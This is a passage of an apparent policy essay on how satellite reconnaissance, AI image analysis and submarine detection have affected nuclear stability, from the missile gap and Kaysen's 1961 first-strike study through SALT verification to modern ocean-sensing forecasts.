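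### What Corona could and could not show

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, succeeded that August after more than a year of failures. It dropped its film in a capsule that parachuted down over the Pacific, where an aircraft caught it in mid-air. The first successful flight covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, notes that Corona operated until May 1972 and that photographic satellites located launch complexes, shipyards, radars and factories.

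The early pictures showed objects as small as about 12 metres across, and later cameras could show objects of about two metres. That was enough to recognise a missile base by its roads, fences and launch pads, particularly once analysts knew what the Soviet test range looked like. But Corona could not photograph through cloud or at night, and no camera could show how many warheads a missile carried. The film also took days or weeks to reach an analyst, though this delay hardly mattered for launch pads, which stayed in the same place.

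### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. This supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an August 1960 intelligence estimate later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows how thin the evidence was. American intelligence agencies could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range, so they reasoned from what they thought Soviet strategy required, including how many missiles it would take to cripple U.S. bomber bases.

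The agencies disagreed and presented three alternative forecasts of the Soviet programme. The army and navy expected 200 launchers by the middle of 1963, the director of Central Intelligence 400, and the air force 700. In May 1961 CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) recorded the numbers these forecasts had implied for the middle of that year. By June the main official estimate had fallen to between 50 and 100, although figures within the intelligence community ranged from "a few" to 125. A memorandum published by the Office of the Historian called the main estimate "probably too high".

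On 21 September the agencies cut the figure again. They had now positively identified long-range missile launch complexes for the first time, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
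| Director of Central Intelligence, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Main official estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | |
| Air force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The real number was four, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, not counting the pads at the test range. American intelligence had established this by the time of the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The director's forecast for 1961 had been nearly forty times too high. Even the estimate of September 1961 was at least twice the true figure, because the agencies allowed for sites they had not found. They thought they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, which allowed the air force to keep its higher number.

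The Soviet Union had so few launchers because its first intercontinental missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and its leaders had decided to wait for a better one. The United States was then about to have 79 intercontinental missiles and 80 missiles on submarines, so the missile gap favoured the Americans.

In 1960 the army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were overestimating the number of missiles because they dismissed the failure to find launch sites as insufficient evidence. He was right, but he could not prove it, because the missiles might have been in places nobody had photographed. Satellites photographed much more ground, so a failure to find launch sites became much stronger evidence that they did not exist.

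Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, credits the U-2 and Corona with the breakthrough. The agency has an interest in that account, and many lines describing sources are still blacked out in the published September estimate. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, was also passing secrets to the West that year. But a spy could hardly have searched half of the likely deployment areas, so satellites probably provided most of the evidence. That evidence did not always make the Soviet threat look smaller. The September estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

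The forecast that satellites would calm fears was correct about this episode, at least in Washington, but less accurate about the arms race. Bird and Bird say the new estimate gave the government a more rational basis for planning its weapons programmes, yet the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The new knowledge did not calm Soviet leaders. In October 1961 President John F. Kennedy approved a speech in which Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, hinted that the Americans knew how weak the Soviet missile force was. Khrushchev had exaggerated its strength for years. Some historians think he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he could no longer bluff. Shorter-range missiles could reach American cities from Cuba, which would have partly made up for his shortage of intercontinental missiles.

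### The first-strike study of 1961

The White House was studying a nuclear first strike the same month the estimate fell. The Soviet Union had threatened Western access to Berlin, and the only American war plan was an all-out attack on more than 1,000 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. Planners expected the attack to kill 37 to 54 per cent of the Soviet population.

In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, proposed a smaller attack. If fighting over Berlin went badly, the United States would have the option of striking first at the Soviet weapons that could reach it. He counted 88 aim points: 46 at the Soviet bombers' home bases, 26 at bases where they would refuel, and 16 at missile sites. The first wave would cover the 62 points at home bases and missile sites within about 15 minutes. Because 21 of these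 were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, 41 American bombers would be enough. Kaysen raised the number to 55 to allow for losing a quarter on the way. The bombers would fly low and separately to avoid Soviet radar. He thought the first raid might kill between half a million and a million people.

Satellites contributed less to this plan than its date suggests. Bomber bases, which were large and long established, accounted for 72 of the 88 aim points. Targeting the missile sites depended more on recent intelligence. Kaysen allowed for at most eight sites, with two aim points each, and wrote that the United States could target only four of them at the time. A raid this small would have made no sense if the Soviet Union had possessed the 150 launchers in the earlier forecast. But Kaysen finished the study 16 days before the agencies issued their lower estimate, and one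 of his appendices still credited the Soviet Union with 52 intercontinental missiles.

Interest in striking first was also older than Corona, though satellites made the idea look more practical. The American Prospect's *Did the U.S. Military Plan a Nuclear First Strike for 1963?* (1994) dates American planning for a pre-emptive attack to 1957.

The best support for the Soviet objection came from General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes a meeting on 20 September at which Power told Kennedy that, if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. Power also wanted to resume U-2 flights, because he did not believe that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads. Kennedy did not comment on the advice but asked how quickly the Soviet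 Union could launch its missiles. He was told that it would take five to ten minutes if the missiles were fuelled and their crews alert, and up to three hours if they were on routine standby.

The pictures might have missed some weapons, which was a strong argument against the plan. Kaysen warned that there might be more missile sites, bombers might have moved to other airfields, and submarines might be at sea. He calculated that a few large weapons on New York and Chicago could kill between 5 and 13 million Americans. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff showed little interest in Kaysen's proposal, and Khrushchev soon dropped his deadline on Berlin.

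### National technical means

The Soviet Union objected to spying from space until it could do the same. It flew its first successful photographic satellite in 1962, and the following year, at the United Nations, it dropped its demand for a ban.

Nine years later, satellites made the first SALT agreements possible. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, so the two treaties of May 1972 relied on "national technical means", meaning each state's own satellites and other remote sensors, to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide weapons from them. The treaties did not mention satellites, because both governments still treated theirs as secret.

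SALT limited launchers but not warheads because satellites could count only the launchers. A silo takes many months to dig and a submarine has to leave its building hall, so satellites could photograph both.

The system worked well on fixed sites. In 1973 American analysts noticed that the Soviet Union was digging silos of a new design, which could have broken the limit. They raised the matter in a joint commission that the treaties had set up for such questions. Soviet officials replied that the silos were for launch crews, not missiles, and the Americans accepted this after watching construction continue.

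In his 1986 essay *The Long Peace*, the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave satellites much of the credit for the absence of war between the superpowers. He suggested that the "reconnaissance revolution" might rival the nuclear revolution in importance, because it made surprise attacks much harder to prepare and arms agreements possible to check. The missile gap and SALT support both parts of his argument. But Gaddis also listed several other causes of the peace, including fear of nuclear weapons and the simplicity of a world with two great powers. All of these causes were present at once, so we cannot tell from the record how much satellites contributed.

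The same kind of satellite picture can be dangerous at one time and reassuring at another. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, which stood in the open and took time to fuel, so their survival depended on secrecy. By 1972 it had about 1,500, many of them in hardened silos, as well as missiles on submarines. The Americans knew where every silo was but still could not have escaped retaliation if they had struck first.

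Reconnaissance satellites pose the greatest danger to weapons that survive only because the enemy does not know where they are. Mobile launchers are the clearest example on land, because they have little protection besides concealment. Many analysts distinguish between counting fixed weapons, which reassures, and locating mobile ones in real time, which threatens. Kaysen's study suggests that this distinction is slightly wrong, since the targets in his plan were fixed.

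Arms negotiators found a way to count mobile launchers without tracking them. In 1972 the United States declared that it would regard mobile land-based intercontinental missiles as contrary to the aims of SALT, partly because they were hard to count. The START treaty of 1991 allowed them but confined them to known bases except during exercises. A few times a year, either side could ask the other to open the shelter roofs at a base and display the launchers to the requesting side's satellites for some hours. This showed how many launchers were there without revealing where they would go in a crisis.

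### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies tried to find Iraq's mobile missile launchers while Iraq was using them. Iraq fired about 90 conventionally armed Scud missiles at Israel and the Gulf states. American early-warning satellites detected the launches, and the allies controlled the air over a largely empty desert. They flew well over a thousand sorties against the launchers and other Scud targets.

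Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers. The official American air power survey, published in 1993, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Many of the reported kills were probably decoys or ordinary lorries. Pilots saw the flash of a rocket launch on 42 occasions, but located the launcher well enough to drop a bomb in only eight of those cases. The Iraqi launch crews had learned to fire and drive away within minutes.

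The hunt may still have helped, because Iraq fired fewer missiles after the first ten days, although the rate rose again near the end. Such harassment is useful in a conventional war but not for disarming a nuclear power, since one surviving launcher can destroy a city.

Conditions in Iraq were about as favourable as an attacker could expect, but the technology used there is now 35 years old. In June 2025 Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers in twelve days, with drones and aircraft over the country for much of that time. If that figure is right, attackers have become much better at finding and destroying launchers. Yet Iran was still firing missiles on the last morning, and a nuclear power is unlikely to hold its fire for twelve days while an enemy destroys its launchers.

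### Tracking launchers with AI

To threaten Russia's or China's mobile launchers, an attacker would need frequent images in all weather, a way to recognise launchers in those images, and a weapon that could reach the launchers before they moved. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) examines each requirement.

Imaging satellites have become far cheaper, and their pictures sharper. A French SPOT satellite of the late 1980s weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost 200 million dollars and could show details ten metres across. A modern SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than five million dollars and can show details half a metre across. But ordinary cameras need daylight and clear skies, which they have over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found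 that a satellite could have photographed all four at once for less than one per cent of the year.

Radar satellites can look for mobile launchers at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost 33 to 46 billion dollars to develop and build. They could have observed a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time at a resolution of one metre. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for five to ten million dollars each. Each covers about a hundredth of the area one of the large satellites would have covered, so matching the 21 would take about 2,100, at a cost of roughly 10 to 20 billion dollars before launch. A rich country could afford that, so cost no longer protects mobile launchers as it did in 2007.

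People could never look through so many images, so analysts expect the search for launchers to depend on AI. An algorithm would learn from labelled examples to tell a launcher from other vehicles. This is difficult even for a very good algorithm because launchers are rare. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an algorithm that mistakes only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies a million other vehicles for each launcher. An attacker could reduce the number of other vehicles by watching only the roads around known bases. Looking again would also help, but only to a limited extent, because a lorry that resembles a launcher in one picture will probably resemble one in the next.

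An algorithm may also be wrong without any sign of it. In a US Air Force test, a program trained to recognise a single missile from an oblique angle had to find several from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. A commander who believed that figure might order an attack that left most of the launchers intact.

A defender can deliberately make recognition harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a small intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry, one of hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. Generative AI could now produce false radio traffic for cheap decoy transmitters, with hundreds of decoys for each real transmitter. Researchers have found that small, deliberate changes to an image can make an algorithm misclassify it. The same changes often fool other algorithms,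 so a defender may not need to know which one the enemy uses.

Each side can study the other's tricks and respond, and neither has a method that always works. But the attacker has to succeed on the first attempt. In 1991 the Patriot missile defence system failed at first against Iraq's Scuds because they broke up unexpectedly as they fell, and engineers had to modify its software eleven times during the war. An attacker in a nuclear war would have no chance to make such corrections. A careful defender will also keep its best countermeasures out of peacetime exercises, so that the enemy can't train its algorithms on them.

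Fetter and Sankaran expect a capable country to be able to protect its launchers in these ways. One of their supporting arguments is weaker now, because it cites a 2020 study's prediction that further progress in machine learning would become unaffordable, and AI has improved enormously since then. Their points about decoys and rare targets do not depend on slow progress, and neither does the problem of hitting a launcher that moves during the 20 to 40 minutes a long-range missile needs to arrive. An attacker could send new coordinates to a missile in flight, but the United States has refused to equip its nuclear missiles for this because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead.

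The more serious danger may come before the launchers leave their bases. A country that keeps most of its launchers in garrison in peacetime plans to disperse them in a crisis. If satellites and AI can detect the preparations, an enemy that already expects war could see a last chance to strike the launchers while they are still together, without having to track them on the road. The defender could keep more launchers on patrol at all times, which would make them safer against a surprise attack but would put more nuclear weapons on the roads, with more opportunities for accidents.

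Fetter and Sankaran doubt that countermeasures will be enough to reassure governments, which may also build more missiles. Lieber and Press, who argue that better sensors are making mobile forces vulnerable, would expect the same. North Korea has more to fear than Russia or China because it is small, and the US military has already funded research on using AI to detect North Korean launch preparations.

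### Better monitoring and better spying

AI could also help verify arms control agreements, as human analysts did for SALT. It could search whole countries for new silos and detect unusual activity at missile bases far more often than people can. Private researchers found China's new silo fields in 2021 using commercial satellite images, so even countries without spy satellites can now check some claims about nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran think this openness could make nuclear forces more predictable and discourage worst-case estimates that feed arms races, as those behind the missile gap did.

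Governments have few other ways to check on one another. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, a later version of Eisenhower's idea, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Rakotoarimanga (2026) points out in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that the last binding rules on openness about American and Russian strategic forces ended when New START expired on 5 February 2026. Both countries can still use their satellites. But New START had also continued the 1972 promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites or hide weapons from them, and no strategic arms treaty now includes those promises. AI will be less useful for verification if states are free to deceive it.

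The political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that better monitoring can also mean better spying. A state will accept monitoring only if the information that proves its compliance does not also expose its weaknesses. New sensors make it easier to check an agreement from a distance, but they also collect a lot of other information, and the state being watched cannot control how the other side uses it. The Soviet Union raised a narrower version of this objection in 1955.

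Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Vaynman's argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. He thinks AI makes the problem worse because it can be used to draw conclusions from data that looked harmless when a state handed it over. The state must therefore consider what future systems might infer from stored records. If it shares less in response, its rival has greater doubts about its compliance and asks for more access. A better monitoring system could then make an agreement harder to reach. Daley proposes designing monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying, and letting that state check what the other side has collected.

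The START displays came close to this standard, since they revealed the number of launchers at a base but little about their movements. AI may let a government learn more about the same bases. The government could train an algorithm on years of archived images, collected without its rival's cooperation, to identify when each regiment leaves its garrison, which roads it prefers and where it stops. Daley concedes that no agreed safeguard can limit what a state's own intelligence services infer from other sources. A new treaty could still restrict the weapons that would make such knowledge dangerous, for example by keeping fast, accurate missiles out of range of the other side's mobile launchers.

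## Ballistic-missile submarines and the search for them

Satellites can count silos and sometimes find mobile launchers, but they cannot detect a submarine deep under water. A ballistic-missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden. Strategists expected SSBNs to make nuclear war less likely, because a crew that the enemy cannot find has no reason to fire early. This was largely true of American submarines but not of Soviet ones, which the US Navy regularly followed for about a decade.

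### The Polaris debate

The first American missile submarine, the *George Washington*, went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 Polaris missiles, each with a range of about 2,200 kilometres. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, argued that a modest number of these submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. They could destroy its cities after any surprise attack, so the United States would not need to match every new Soviet missile or decide within minutes whether a warning was real.

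The air force replied that a threat to cities was not enough. It argued that Polaris was too inaccurate to destroy hardened missile sites, and that a president might hesitate to attack cities if the Soviet Union could then destroy American ones. The air force also wanted its own Strategic Air Command to control the submarines. President Eisenhower left the submarines with the navy but had officers of both services draw up a single target list. The United States had built 41 missile submarines by 1967, and it built 1,000 Minuteman missiles as well, so Polaris did not restrain the arms race the way Burke had hoped it would.

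Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, had already objected to relying on any single weapon, and complained that enthusiasts were presenting Polaris and Minuteman as a guaranteed solution to the problem of deterrence. In his view, a retaliatory force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its targets. A force with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of these six requirements would have only a 53 per cent chance of meeting them all.

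Polaris was well suited to surviving an attack, but Wohlstetter expected "severe problems" with the order to retaliate, since an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres. The missile's small payload left little room for devices to confuse the defences. Its small, inaccurate warheads would also be a weakness if the Soviet Union built shelters. He estimated that five half-megaton warheads could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if the city had strong shelters. He also saw that submarines could threaten the other side's retaliatory force, because bombers at their bases would have some warning of an attack by other bombers but very little of missiles fired from the sea.

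Communicating with submarines proved as difficult as Wohlstetter expected. Ordinary radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a submarine on patrol listens for very-low-frequency signals with an antenna near the surface. The United States built large transmitters to send these signals, along with aircraft that could take over if an attack destroyed the transmitters. Governments also gave crews the means to act alone. Until the late 1990s, American crews could launch without a code from outside the submarine, though they were forbidden to launch without an order. British prime ministers still write a letter for each submarine's commander to open if the government has ceased to exist. Such arrangements make retaliation more certain but depend on the crew's discipline.

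The Cuban Missile Crisis showed the danger of a submarine crew being cut off from its commanders. American warships dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine, which carried a nuclear torpedo but no ballistic missiles, had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo until other officers calmed him.

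The forecast that warning times would be short also came true. From the late 1960s, Soviet Yankee-class submarines, each carrying 16 missiles, patrolled off the American coasts. Their missiles could have reached some bomber bases in about ten minutes, roughly a third of the time needed by a missile launched from Soviet territory.

### Following Soviet submarines

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that the US Navy came much closer than many experts realised to finding missile submarines reliably enough to destroy them in a first strike. These experts thought that nobody could do this.

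Soviet submarines based in the north had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to bring their early missiles within range of the United States. The US Navy had laid lines of microphones on the seabed. This network, called SOSUS, used the deep sound channel, a layer about 600 to 1,200 metres down at middle latitudes. Sound travels more slowly there than in the warmer water above or the higher-pressure water below. Because sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly, it stays in the layer and carries a long way. SOSUS can detect less than one watt of sound from several hundred kilometres away, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

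SOSUS gave only a rough position, so the navy sent an attack submarine, a type built to hunt ships and other submarines, to intercept and follow the Soviet vessel. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the target again. In March 1978 the USS *Batfish*, towing a line of microphones more than 300 metres long, met a Yankee-class submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* reports that *Batfish* travelled 10,369 miles while shadowing the Yankee for 8,871 miles, apparently without the Soviet crew noticing. Trailing was so common that American submarines collided with submarines they were following at least three times in 1970 alone.

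Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said that the navy knew where each Soviet submarine was, in port or at sea. He felt sure it could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. He was recalling his own fleet's success, and "something quite serious" may fall well short of destroying them all. A 90 per cent chance of staying with each of ten submarines would give the navy only a 35 per cent chance of staying with all ten, and a single Yankee-class submarine that escaped could fire 16 missiles.

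Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have worked. In *Article Review 41*, a largely admiring review, Ross (2015) expected critics to object to how often they rely on words such as "surely", "likely" and "could have". Much of the evidence, especially on intercepted communications, is still secret. The collisions and the record of the *Batfish* are firmer evidence, and they show that the navy could follow individual submarines for weeks. Long and Green quote the physicist Richard Garwin, who had called it "inconceivable" that covert trailing of a whole fleet could last, as an example of misplaced confidence. He underrated the navy's abilities, but he was right that the other side would find a countermeasure.

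### The retreat to defended waters

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. The Deltas did not have to pass the microphones in the Atlantic and could stay in the Barents Sea or the Sea of Okhotsk, where Soviet ships, aircraft and attack submarines protected them. Analysts call these areas bastions.

Much of this water is too shallow for the deep sound channel, so even an object not designed to be quiet can be detected only from much closer. The 2026 study of underwater data centres estimates that a microphone could detect a cluster of them at a depth of 35 metres only from within about 5 to 20 kilometres.

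The US Navy adapted by sending ships towing very long lines of microphones towards the bastions and developing portable arrays to lay on the seabed nearby. American submarines also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in both seas, which revealed when and how Soviet submarines patrolled. An attack submarine waiting outside the port could still follow a Delta.

In 1986 the U.S. Navy published its Maritime Strategy, which said that its attack submarines would enter the bastions and threaten Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. Supporters expected this to keep the Soviet fleet busy at home. But carrying out the strategy would also have destroyed part of the Soviet retaliatory force, and Soviet leaders might have mistaken the losses for the start of a first strike.

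Civilian analysts doubted that the plan would work, and Soviet submarines were becoming quieter. *Can Russian strategic submarines survive at sea?* (1994) calculated how far away American submarines could hear Russian ones. It found that routine covert trailing in the bastions was implausible if Russia used advanced silencing and maintained its submarines properly. By then the Cold War was over, so nobody learned whether the Maritime Strategy would have succeeded.

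### What the Soviet Union knew

*Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I* reports that American trailing of Soviet submarines was so secret that even top-secret navy papers did not mention it until the late 1970s. According to a history quoted in *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), trailing depended on the submarines staying noisy and continuing to patrol in the open sea, and on the Soviets never realising how often the Americans followed them.

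The Soviet Union found out through Americans who sold it naval secrets. The best known, John Walker, did so from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. Rear Admiral Sumner Shapiro, the director of naval intelligence in 1978, believed that these secrets showed Soviet leaders that their submarines were vulnerable. Soviet leaders also had public evidence. The Center for Naval Analyses' 1986 study *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* concluded that a reasonable reader of official American statements since 1970 would infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets.

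It is harder to say how much this knowledge changed Soviet behaviour. Soviet engineers began work on the Delta's long-range missile in the mid-1960s, before there were any Yankees to trail, so trailing cannot have been the original reason for the missile. But the heavy investment in quieter submarines and defended waters is consistent with the Soviet government knowing that its submarines were in danger. The Soviet Union could also tolerate some losses at sea because it kept most of its warheads on land.

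The Soviet retreat reduced one danger by giving American leaders more warning, since a missile fired from the Barents Sea takes far longer to reach the United States than one fired from just off the coast. Geist and Lohn expect a threatened state to adopt riskier postures. This case does not fit that expectation well, although the Soviet Union was also preparing its land-based missiles to launch on warning at the time.

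### The submarine as a first-strike weapon

Polaris could threaten cities but not silos, which made it a poor weapon for a first strike. The Trident II missile, which entered service in 1990, removed that limit. Its warheads land within about a hundred metres of their targets, while those of the first Polaris typically missed by more than a kilometre. Lieber and Press found that submarine warheads had become better at destroying hardened silos, and greater accuracy largely accounts for the improvement.

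Burke's argument still holds for American crews, who have no need to fire early. But Russian planners now have to consider that missiles from submarines nobody can find could destroy most of Russia's silos, possibly with less warning than missiles launched from American territory would give. The early forecasts treated a submarine's ability to hide as good for both sides, which was true only while its missiles were inaccurate.

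### Fifty years of transparent oceans

In the mid-1970s George Heilmeier, director of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set the agency the goal of making the oceans "transparent", so that submarines could not hide in them. Analysts have predicted this ever since. The National Interest's *Are U.S. Navy Ballistic Missile Submarines In Big Trouble?* (2019) describes a Cold War calculation by Roger Speed, a navy consultant, that Soviet ships towing microphones could find American missile submarines. There is no public evidence that the Soviet Union ever followed one for long. The US Navy had taken the possibility seriously enough to set up a programme to look for weaknesses, based on what physics allowed as well as what the Soviet Union was known to be doing.

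In January 2015 Bryan Clark, a former submariner, argued in a study reported in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* that new sonar, flashing lights and cheap computing were making submarines much easier to detect. An Australian study, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), looked ahead to the 2050s and warned that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable". Armed Forces Press (2025) quoted a prediction that by the 2030s the oceans might be as transparent to sensors as the skies.

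The forecasts up to 2015 have not come true for American submarines, and it is too early to judge the later ones. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, finds that the distances at which submarines can hear one another still seem to be shrinking. The US Navy's one great success, against Soviet Yankee-class submarines, came from using microphones to detect noisy submarines that had to take a narrow route to the open sea.

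More exotic sensors have repeatedly disappointed. A submarine's reactor gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass through seawater almost unhindered, so in principle no submarine can hide them. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculates that a detector with 20,000 tonnes of liquid in the Strait of Gibraltar would register on average 1.6 of these particles from a passing submarine and 0.1 from other sources. Raising the alarm after a single particle would catch 82 per cent of submarines, but would also produce a false alarm in 10 per cent of the periods without a submarine. Waiting for two particles would reduce false alarms to about half a per cent of those periods, but would miss nearly half of the submarines. Across the 800 kilometres between Greenland and Britain, even 80 such detectors would give only a weak signal.

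### What AI adds to the search

Interest in AI has revived the forecast. The engineer David Stupples argues in an article described by Asia Times that AI could combine data from many kinds of sensor, work without tiring and learn to predict where submarines will go. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* predicts that thousands of underwater drones will make missile submarines easier to find. According to Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, China is building a five-layer sensor network that extends from the seabed to space.

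The most recent study of these technologies, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), concludes that the only one that can improve detection is AI that processes the sound from passive sonar, which listens without sending a signal. He calls the gains evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an earlier summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explained that quantum sensors do not address the real obstacles to detection, and that satellites and lasers would need implausible advances.

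The physics of sound explains why better processing helps only so much. Suppose that AI lets a sonar detect a sound half as strong as before. If the sound spreads equally in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so the sonar's range grows by about 40 per cent. That is a useful gain, but natural variation can be far larger. Stefanick reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. He gives these estimates of how far away various sensors can detect a submarine, the first two from a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa:

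| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large seabed array | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |
| Magnetic sensor | about 1 km | about 1 km |
| Electric-field sensor | tens of metres | tens of metres |

The strait is 250 kilometres wide. Two seabed arrays could cover it if each could pick up a submarine's sound from 63 kilometres away in every direction, but it would take 25 if the range were only five kilometres. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetic sensors could detect a submarine from six kilometres. Because a magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, such a sensor would have to be about 200 times as sensitive as one that works at one kilometre, and a decoy with a much weaker field could then cause a false detection.

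An attacker also has to search a large area for a target that moves. If *T* is the time a perfect sensor would need to sweep the whole area once, the chance of finding a submarine that moves at random within time *t* is about

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

A 95 per cent chance of finding a particular submarine takes as long as three full sweeps of the search area, and a 99 per cent chance takes as long as more than four. An attack submarine that moves at ten knots and can hear for five kilometres on either side would need about 225 days to sweep a million square kilometres, an area smaller than the Barents Sea. Ten such submarines would need more than two months to have a 95 per cent chance.

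Large numbers of drones could replace attack submarines, but they are slow and have limited power. A drone that moves at five knots and detects submarines within one kilometre covers about 440 square kilometres a day. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres, and searching just ten million once a day would take more than 22,000 such drones. A drone that found a submarine would then have to keep up with it. Russia's Surrogat, a large underwater drone, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. At five knots, it would cover that distance in about six days, while a missile submarine can stay at sea for months.

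The drones would also have to share what they heard. A single passive sensor usually shows only the direction of a sound, so working out a submarine's course takes several sensors or one that can manoeuvre faster than its target. AI works best on the raw data from all the sensors together, but underwater links carry little data. Messages sent far under water travel mainly as sound, which takes more than a minute to cover 100 kilometres and can reveal the sender's position. Horowitz cites these limits and, drawing on John Gower, a former British rear admiral, adds that even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take a very large number of sensors. He concludes that progress in AI would not be enough without better batteries and smaller electronics.

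As in the search for mobile launchers, false alarms far outnumber real targets. Making the sensors less sensitive reduces false alarms but misses more submarines. Stefanick explains that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power. A defender can add false targets by using decoys that play a recording of a real submarine, and the Surrogat's makers say it can imitate one. AI might learn to recognise such decoys, but it cannot recover a sound completely masked by noise.

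These arguments rest on published research, so they could miss a secret breakthrough. Outside experts in the 1970s also based their confidence on published research, while the US Navy was secretly following Soviet Yankee-class submarines. But the navy succeeded because its submarines were much quieter than the Soviet ones, an advantage that outsiders could understand. To make today's quiet submarines easy to follow, an AI system would have to overcome limits of noise, power and communication that do not depend on the quality of its software.

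### Whose submarines are safe

Owen Cote, an American specialist on submarine warfare, argued in 2019 that whether missile submarines can stay hidden depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where (NOSI, *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*). American submarines are very quiet and have direct access to the open ocean. The Columbia class, which will replace them, will use an electric motor instead of noisy gears (Defense One, 2020). *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming will alter how sound travels in the sea, and therefore how well submarines can hide.

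Chinese submarines are probably noisier, and they have to pass through straits that the United States and Japan watch. China keeps them close to home, where Stefanick thinks new technology will help the defender more than the attacker. Sensors and drones are easier to maintain near one's own coast, and the defender can use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound, without worrying about being heard. While an American attack submarine searches for the missile submarine, the defender searches for the attack submarine. If the defender is likely to find its target three times as quickly, it has a 75 per cent chance of finding it first. Stefanick expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years.

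Britain and France have less margin for error than the United States because each may have only one missile submarine on patrol. If an enemy had a 10 per cent chance of following any given submarine, it would have the same chance of following Britain's whole force at sea. Its chance of following all of eight American submarines would be one in 100 million, if the chances were independent.

A conventional war could put missile submarines at risk even if nobody meant to attack them. Chinese attack submarines and missile submarines use some of the same waters, and an American crew might sink a missile submarine while hunting attack submarines. Stefanick cites a study by David Logan that suggests limiting operations against Chinese missile submarines and the forces that support them. Such limits would require the US Navy to give up some of its advantage in a conventional war, but they would be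 easier to accept if AI could reliably tell the two types of submarine apart.

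## Early computers in warning and command

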